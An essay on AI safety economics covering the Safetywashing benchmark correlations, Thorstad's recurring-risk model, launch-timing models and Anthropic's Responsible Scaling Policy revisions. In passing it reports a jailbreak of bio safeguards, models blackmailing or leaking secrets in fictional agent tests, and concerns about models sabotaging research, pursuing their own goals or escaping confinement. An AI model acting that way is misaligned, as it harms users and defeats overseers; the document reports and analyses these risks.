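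But AI developers might compensate more than drivers do. A reckless driver risks his own life, while an AI company imposes most of the risk on other people, as the drivers in Peltzman's study did on pedestrians. Developers could also respond to a safety improvement by making their systems a hundred times more powerful, which drivers can't do with their cars. Cappelen and colleagues offer a closer comparison. They accept that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft, and so to deadlier crashes. They think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this, but they would be more worried about an aircraft that could carry millions of people.

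### Which safety measures are chalk?

As a rough test, a safety measure probably makes more powerful systems usable if a company that cared only about profit would pay for it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer, clearly passes this test. Sterri and Skjelbred write that it and similar techniques have arguably been crucial to the commercial success of AI. Reducing false statements also passes, as does much of the work on getting AI systems to follow complicated instructions. Resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, passes too, because companies will give a model access to their accounts only if strangers can't easily take control of it.

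Other measures limit damage or keep dangerous abilities out of a model. Developers can remove material about weapons from the training data, keep the most dangerous functions from most users, or protect a model from theft. Governments can stockpile vaccines and prepare to disconnect a system that is doing harm. Customers rarely pay extra for these measures, so the climber argument has little force against them unless they encourage developers to build something more powerful.

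Several common measures could fall in either group. A company might use a secure sandbox to contain the model it already has, or to justify training one it would otherwise consider too dangerous. Evaluations can stop a release or reassure people who were about to object to it. Interpretability research might expose a model's bad aims or help engineers improve its performance. For these measures, what the company commits to doing with the results matters more than the technique.

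Commercial demand also limits how much harm a safety researcher can do by working on chalk. If companies would have paid for the improvement anyway, the researcher only makes it arrive a little sooner, so the effect on power and safety is smaller than you would expect from the technique's importance.

Wei Dai instead divides safety problems by how well company leaders and policymakers understand them. He calls a problem "legible" if they understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't understand. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing extinction, and that explaining an obscure problem to leaders may be almost as good as solving it. In the climbing analogy, explaining the problem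 would be like showing the climber that the rock above her is loose.

Dai's argument assumes that leaders would wait. Several commenters doubted this, and if they are right, leaving a well-understood problem unsolved gains little time and makes the deployed system more dangerous. Dai also restates the researcher Paul Christiano's reply that work on easier problems, such as aligning current models, may teach researchers what they need to tackle harder ones. The strength of that reply depends on whether the methods carry over to systems more capable than the people checking them.

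### Does safety work make AI more capable?

The best-known experiment on this point is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022). People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The training made the small model much better at doing what people asked without teaching it more about the world. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year. An alignment technique had made existing abilities far easier to sell, as the comparison premise predicts.

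Most other evidence is about test scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure anything besides general ability. They combined each chat model's results on 12 ability tests into a single capability score, then calculated how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. This correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

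| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
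| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this standard the first three safety benchmarks are hardly distinct from ability tests. Ren and colleagues found the same problem in about half the benchmarks they studied. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

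These correlations show that a company could raise many safety scores just by training a larger model. They don't show that safety work makes models more capable, because they compare different models rather than the same model before and after a safety technique. The last row supports part of the getting-worse premise, since more capable models contained more information that could help someone make a weapon.

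Newer studies suggest that the pattern depends on what a test measures and how researchers score it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. When they gave equal weight to identifying safe and unsafe records, R-Judge scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When they counted only how often a model correctly identified safe records, the correlation was 0.16.

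Wang and colleagues also scored models on whether they avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44, although they did better at ordinary customer-service tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. If this holds for newer models, greater capability won't be enough to make them safe, and developers will need measures that target the bad behaviour directly.

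The samples are small, though. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks, which looked like a clear trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

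## What a reduction is worth when the danger returns: Thorstad's model

The climber argument relies on later failures being worse than early ones. Even if they are no worse, a safeguard that gets humanity through this decade is worth less if the same danger returns in the next. The inequality in the first section leaves this out because it multiplies the reduction in risk by a fixed *L*, the loss in a catastrophe. *L* depends on later dangers, because a catastrophe destroys the future people would otherwise have had, and those dangers affect how long that future would have been.

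In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad extended a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to work out how large this effect could be. He developed the argument further in *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. Thorstad challenges the claim that reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, has astronomical value because so many people could live in the future. Many who make this claim also think the risk is high (Ord puts it at one in six by 2100), and Thorstad argues that the second belief undermines the first.

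### The model

Divide the future into periods, which in Thorstad's papers are centuries. Each period carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and each period that humanity survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving the first *i* periods is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

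Now suppose a safeguard cuts the first period's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and changes nothing afterwards. The chance of surviving the first period rises by *fr*. Survivors get that period, worth *v*, and then face the same future as before, so surviving is worth

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.

The value of the safeguard is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

A higher risk gives the safeguard more to prevent but leaves proportionally less of a future to save, so the two effects cancel. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%. If the safeguard instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing 0.1 points is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%.

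### Three futures for the same safeguard

Take a safeguard that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%. Its value depends on what happens after the first century.

| Risk after the first century | Future without the cut | Future with the cut | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to 20% | 4*v* | 4.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Stays at 18% because people keep up the cut | 4*v* | 4.56*v* | 0.56*v* |
| Falls permanently to 0.1%, with or without the cut | 800*v* | 820*v* | 20*v* |

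Keeping up the safeguard forever is worth only about half a century, because most futures still end within a few centuries at a risk of 18%. In the last row, the risk later falls for other reasons, and the safeguard makes people two percentage points more likely to be alive when it does. Two per cent of 1,000*v* is 20*v*, so the same work is worth 200 times as much as in the first row.

That figure shrinks quickly if safety takes longer to arrive. Thorstad calculates that the cut is worth 16*v* if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8*v* if it lasts ten and 0.4*v* if it lasts twenty. The figure also shrinks if the later risk is higher, falling to 1.6*v* when two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 1%. Assuming that each century will be better than the last helps less than one might expect. A tenth off a constant 20% risk is worth 0.5*v* if the value of a century grows in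 proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number.

So anyone who claims that small reductions in risk have enormous value needs a reason to expect lasting safety. Certainty isn't necessary. Let *s* be the probability that risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and suppose that otherwise it stays at 20%. The cut is then worth

20*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)

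centuries. A 10% chance of lasting safety is enough to make it worth about 2.1*v*, some twenty times its value without that chance.

On the same numbers, an ambitious strategy that raises *s* by one percentage point is worth about 8*v*, because humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and lasting safety would then add 995*v* to its future. That is more than the safeguard's value unless *s* is already above about 40%. Over the very long run, most of the value of an incremental measure comes from keeping people alive until some larger effort succeeds.

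### Reasons to expect a time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that a civilisation enters when its technology becomes powerful enough to destroy it, and leaves if it learns restraint. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has gained strength before wisdom. He hopes that humanity will acquire civilisational virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, and that the risk will then fall.

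Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large enough fall in risk. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a single world government would care about fewer than seven times as many people as either country's government does. He thinks this would increase concern about extinction by far less than the pessimist needs. But unity could also reduce the danger by giving countries less reason to race each other to build dangerous technology.

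In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument that Thorstad considers among the best. As people get richer, additional consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. A society that allocates its resources well therefore moves more workers and scientists into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of the safety sector. Under certain conditions, risk rises for a time and then drops exponentially towards zero.

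Thorstad replies that the dangers pessimists fear most, rogue AI and engineered pandemics, grow with technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also create risks, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a milder example, since it made AI models both better behaved and easier to sell. Aschenbrenner's result assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay. These objections show that wealth alone won't bring risk down, though not that risk will stay high.

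Settling other planets would help against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Ord puts natural risks at only one in 10,000 per century. A colony on Mars would be unlikely to stop a machine that had taken control of Earth.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, objects to the assumption of constant risk. It cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. It adds that a constant risk could be much lower than the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. The expected future is 1,000 years if the risk is 0.1% a year and 10,000 years if it is 0.01%, so someone who found the two equally credible should expect an average of 5,500 years. A single constant risk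 of about 0.018% a year would give the same average.

The point about the level of risk helps only with cuts of a fixed number of percentage points, which become more valuable when we are unsure which constant risk is right. A proportional cut is worth *fv* at every constant risk, so this uncertainty doesn't change its value. Beckstead's point is stronger, because an appreciable chance of surviving for a billion years requires some chance that risk falls very low, and the calculation with *s* shows how much even a modest chance is worth.

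Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils, for example by managing other dangers on humanity's behalf. An account of full alignment could give a reason to expect this, but it would have to show that aligned AI would also reduce the other risks, including those from people who use obedient machines to do harm. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at about one in ten this century. If that risk disappeared permanently after 2100 and the others stayed the same, people would still face an existential risk of about 7.4% every century. Cutting this century's total risk by a tenth would then be worth a little over 0.2*v*, far less than 20*v*.

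### Counting only people now alive

Preventing a catastrophe would also save people alive today, and this benefit doesn't depend on what happens in a thousand years. Thorstad accepts that this benefit may be enough to justify some measures. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the methods that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

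They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to derive a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a ten-year programme of vaccines, pathogen detection, nuclear diplomacy and AI research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme would save about 180,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27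 trillion. Counting it only at the end of the decade and discounting it by 7% a year leaves

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans alive today, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is over 20.

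The least certain figure is the reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the worlds that fit what we know about ours. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even for living Americans at a reduction of about 0.077 percentage points, so there isn't much room for error. The case for the AI part may be easier to make. It would cost up to $10 billion, and on the same assumptions it would pay for itself if it had about a one in 50,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

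Recurring danger lowers these benefits too, but only slightly. Someone who would normally live for another 30 years after this decade can expect about 29 of them if the risk of catastrophe stays at 1.85% per decade, and about 22 if it stays at 20%. The higher risk reduces the benefit of saving her by about a quarter, whereas the long-run value in Thorstad's model varied by a factor of 200.

The argument from present lives also limits what governments should spend, which Shulman and Thornley regard as an advantage. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations could demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject such demands. A measure that costs less than the value of the lives it can be expected to save can be justified without that moral view or an account of full alignment.

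### Does AI risk accumulate or come with a change?

In Thorstad's model, humanity faces a risk in every period. Some dangers work like this, but others come with a particular change and then pass. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. It therefore makes sense to leave such a condition quickly. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from entering a new condition, and the total doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. Going slowly may help or hurt, depending on the case.

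The EA Forum page suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest transition risk. This fits a world that builds one superintelligent system, which either takes control or makes everyone safer. It fits current AI development less well, because the risk there is partly a series of transitions and partly a state risk. Companies release new models every few months, and each may have new abilities and faults. People can also steal or misuse existing models at any time.

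A series of small transition risks can add up to a large one. If each new generation of models carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total over 50 generations is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

If the first generation carries a 1% risk and the risk halves with each new generation, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Lasting safety requires the risk to keep falling fast enough, but no generation has to be free of risk. A company that judges each of its models to be "low" risk still needs to explain why the total will stay low.

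### What a delay buys

Suppose a developer could launch a very powerful system now or in a year. Let *x* be the risk of catastrophe from launching now and *y* the risk from launching in a year. Let *b* be the risk of a catastrophe from any other source in the meantime, including a rival's AI. The delay lowers total risk when

*b* + (1 − *b*)*y* < *x*.

When *b* is small, this means roughly that the year's work has to lower the launch risk by more than *b*. If *x* is 10%, *b* is 0.5% and the work brings the launch risk down to 8%, the delay lowers the total to about 8.5%. If the delay lets a careless rival get ahead and raises *b* to 3%, the total is 10.8%, higher than the 10% risk of launching immediately.

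If nobody uses the year to make the system safer, *y* equals *x* and the delay only postpones the danger. The total risk rises slightly, to about 10.5% in the example with *b* at 0.5%. Postponement still has some value, because eight billion people with a 10% chance of dying would gain an expected 800 million years of life from a one-year delay, provided the later failure was no worse than the earlier one.

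Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* models how long humanity should wait before launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above human level. The chance of a good outcome is the chance that humanity survives until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch is safe. Waiting improves this product as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly background risk of extinction. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%.

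A government that thinks mainly of its own survival and fears a war might put the background risk at 1% a year. By the same formula, it should launch once the system's risk falls to about 9%. Binder notes that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity, if the technique makes a system safe enough for a frightened government to launch but still too dangerous for everyone else.

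Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds another cost of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. He counts only the interests of people now alive, and assumes that a successful launch would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If they had to choose between launching now and never launching, launching would lengthen their expected lives whenever

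(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. When Bostrom lets them wait for safety to improve, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's 97% depends on lasting safety as much as Thorstad's 20*v* does. A life expectancy of 1,400 years means that almost nothing kills people after the launch. If people still faced a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, their life expectancy would be about 93 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 57%. His result also leaves out future generations, and he acknowledges that counting them can make very long delays worthwhile.

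Bostrom's analysis of when to pause is useful even to people who reject his high tolerance for risk. Before a very powerful system exists, researchers must study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the system itself in confinement and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress then, followed by about a year of fairly rapid progress, before the work gets harder. A pause of a given length should therefore do more good just before deployment than years earlier. This assumes that the developer can confine the system while studying it, which may be the hardest part if the system tries to escape.

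A pause can also do harm. Bostrom warns that people who see nothing happen during an early pause may refuse a later one when it is needed more. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI abilities could jump suddenly when it ends, leaving less time to correct mistakes than steady progress would.

Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous its system is and tests it repeatedly as the safety work proceeds. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. By that standard, the value of Anthropic's six-week delay depends less on its length than on what the 100 additional safety staff find, and on whether the company would postpone training again if they found something wrong.

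## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from fixed thresholds to published risk reports

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic tried to commit itself in advance to acting on the results of its tests. It named abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards such a model would need, and promised to pause if the abilities arrived before the safeguards were ready. This promise set an absolute threshold, a level of risk above which a developer must not proceed, whatever others do. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. It now regularly publishes estimates of the risk its models create, and allows itself to proceed with a dangerous model partly on the grounds that competitors have dangerous models too.

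### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level combined security against theft with controls on how people could use a model, and more capable models needed higher levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that eleven others had followed by early 2026.

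METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had developed the idea of these policies with Holden Karnofsky before he joined Anthropic. It worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it proposed an escape clause. A developer could keep building more powerful models if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

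Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's first version of the clause was narrower, covering only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, said Anthropic might lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. From then on, the promise to pause depended on what competitors did, although few people outside the company seem to have read it that way.

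Anthropic also rewrote the policy, and it keeps a public log of the versions (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it admitted to several small lapses, including a round of evaluations that it finished three days late and tests that left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that those safeguards didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Each change may have been sensible, but a company can always change a threshold that it sets for itself.

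### What the thresholds achieved

Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he posted on the day of the change, is the most detailed account by an insider, though he was defending his own work.

Karnofsky's best example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The ASL-3 standard required strong resistance for questions about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because of pressure from the policy. But he thinks the policy helped even more with coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and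 get partner companies to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities but cooperated because the company's leaders had publicly declared the goal.

People disagree about how much protection this provided. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed in reply that about ten hours of effort would defeat any model's safeguards. His example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 safeguards didn't cover at the time. One of the testers behind that example then said they had later found a method that worked for biology, that it took about 40 hours of work, and that it stopped working after they reported it. Forty hours wouldn't deter a serious weapons team, although repeated attempts would give Anthropic more chances to notice. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

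Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on security mixed. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy the enormous files that make up a model. But he worries that the focus on these files drew attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access couldn't steal a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the new limits.

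The levels above ASL-3 were the main problem. Staff generally understood them to require protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years. He quotes a study by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible". With the goal so far off, the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. The choice seemed to be between projects that would probably fail and ordinary improvements made in the hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

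The policy also made it harder for Anthropic to admit that a model was dangerous, because declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would require the company to slow down or stop. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

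A decision on 10 February 2026 shows how the pressure could matter. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which concerned a model's ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold.

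### The grey zone

In 2023, Karnofsky and METR imagined that tests would show when AI crossed a line and became dangerous. A company whose AI crossed it could then stop, or announce that it was continuing under the escape clause, and in either case the alarm would help bring about regulation. Karnofsky now thinks they were wrong to expect a single line. He thinks there may be a very wide gap, which he calls the grey zone, between the point where a company can no longer show that risk is low and the point where it can convince others that risk is high.

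In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models gave little help to people trying to make biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high.

Suppose a company will call a risk low only if it can rule out anything above 1%, and governments will act only if they can rule out anything below 10%. If the evidence is consistent with any value between 0.1% and 20%, the company can't call the risk low and governments won't act. Better tests would narrow the range, but the range could stay this wide for years while the models improve.

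Karnofsky concludes that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would look deluded, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. A commenter called aysja draws the opposite lesson, arguing that if nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on it, no company knows which of its models are safe to build. In aysja's view, Anthropic responded to that discovery by giving up its red lines.

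The grey zone, where the evidence of danger is unclear, is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade other people, but it is no reason to think that the risk is acceptable. The 2023 policy put the burden of proof on the developer, and a rule of that kind still works when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added the ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't prove that they were unnecessary. Following the rule at higher levels would be a greater sacrifice. The ASL-3 safeguards cost money and annoyed some customers, whereas meeting the requirements of the next level could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers.

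### What replaced the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force from 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| If a model could | Anthropic plans to | Every developer should |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
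| Help expert teams make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on the most worrying routes | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security against theft by states |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the model's abilities, its tendencies and how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that the model won't do this |
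| Automate the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and check all critical AI development, and assess alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users, nor insiders up to the chief executive, nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic says the recommendations in the right-hand column guide its planning and lobbying, but that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Some of them were commitments before the change. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept all the safeguards already in place, so the change weakened its promise of stronger ones later.

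A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic considers "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on them, but it doesn't promise to delay a model if it misses one. By April, it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. The first goal required only starting the projects, and Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

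Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks. For each danger, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and is going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, but one that relies on this reasoning also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

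The policy requires outside experts to review a report only if it covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and publish their comments. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Karnofsky says the bar is high because people lack experience with such reviews and because qualified reviewers with no connection to the company are hard to find. When he gave these reasons, outsiders had reviewed only one of the four kinds of danger, as a trial, and a review of the first full report had begun.

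Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. According to its log, version 3.1 clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an external review and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from 8 July, sets more precise thresholds than the February version, though they are not always easier to reach. A model now has to replace a world-leading specialist whom an expert team would otherwise need to recruit to make a new weapon, whereas before it had to "significantly help" the team. But the weapon now has to be capable of only as much damage as COVID-19, rather than far more. A model counts as automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers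 at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic must now also say so whenever it removes something from a public report. It had promised the complete text to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest. It also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require a pause.

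### The case for marginal reduction

Karnofsky wants policies like this to reduce risk as much as possible per unit of "business pain", though he says he doesn't value Anthropic's profits for their own sake. He worries that a burdensome safeguard with little benefit uses up the time of the people who care most about safety and tempts everyone else to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose, and that it can turn people against safety measures in general. He adds that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do, so a measure that works at one company without burdening it much has a better chance of becoming law.

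This is also why he prefers goals that are just within reach. He compares them to a runner's personal record, because aiming for that makes a runner faster than aiming for the world record. Jailbreak resistance was such a goal, but security against the best-resourced governments was not. Anthropic had originally chosen its requirements by asking what would make risk low, not whether it could meet them in time.

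The ratio of benefit to cost is good for ranking measures, but it doesn't show when to stop adding them. Suppose one safeguard costs Anthropic $10 million and lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.2 percentage points, while another costs $1 billion and lowers it by 1 point. The cheaper one achieves 20 times as much per dollar and should come first. The expensive one would still save 80 million lives in expectation, at $12.50 each. By the inequality in the first section, society should want both. A company that weighs its own costs heavily might buy only the cheaper one, because it pays the full cost and receives almost none of the benefit.

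With an absolute threshold, Anthropic had a standard, however poor, for how much risk reduction was enough. Karnofsky could answer that a company that falls behind loses its influence over how everyone else builds AI, and that this loss matters more than the billion dollars. That may be true, but the decision then depends on the company's own estimate of its importance.

### Broken expectations

Hardly anyone argued that Anthropic should have kept the promise simply because it had made it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thought the company should answer for having made the promise, because its employees had used it to reassure critics. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic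 replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested the critic hadn't read the policy. Habryka says staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Hubinger answered that he had only been describing what the policy said at the time, not predicting that nobody would change it. Habryka compared this to a website that assures its users it will never share their private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. The comparison is fair as a criticism of the word "commitment". Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely accepted the criticism. He wrote that the company and many of its staff, including himself, had shown poor judgement in making the early commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be.

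Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes and that METR's escape clause had been public from the start. He added that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had relied on it. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh named some ways people might have relied on the commitments, saying that Anthropic had used them to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but thought it was meant to make regulation easier by showing that such rules could work.

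Ó hÉigeartaigh's second claim is more serious, because it would mean that a small measure had crowded out a larger one. Habryka similarly argued that AI safety organisations had put most of their people and money into evaluations and conditional promises when they should have been asking governments for measures that slow AI directly, such as legal liability or limits on new data centres. Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less political support for slowing AI immediately. He also thought that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk and denied researchers a chance to learn from better models. Nobody can know whether a different strategy would have worked better, but neither approach had led to a law that would stop a dangerous model.

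### What constrains the company now

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public criticism and perhaps attention from regulators. Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it reports that risk is too high and then justifies going ahead. They became more positive partly because they had never really expected Anthropic to pause. They would rather have an honest statement of what the company will do than a promise it would break, and they value the new information about internal models.

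They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made without falling behind, such as minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve any model above a certain level of ability. These suggestions weaken Karnofsky's case that flexibility was necessary, since none would force the company to stop.

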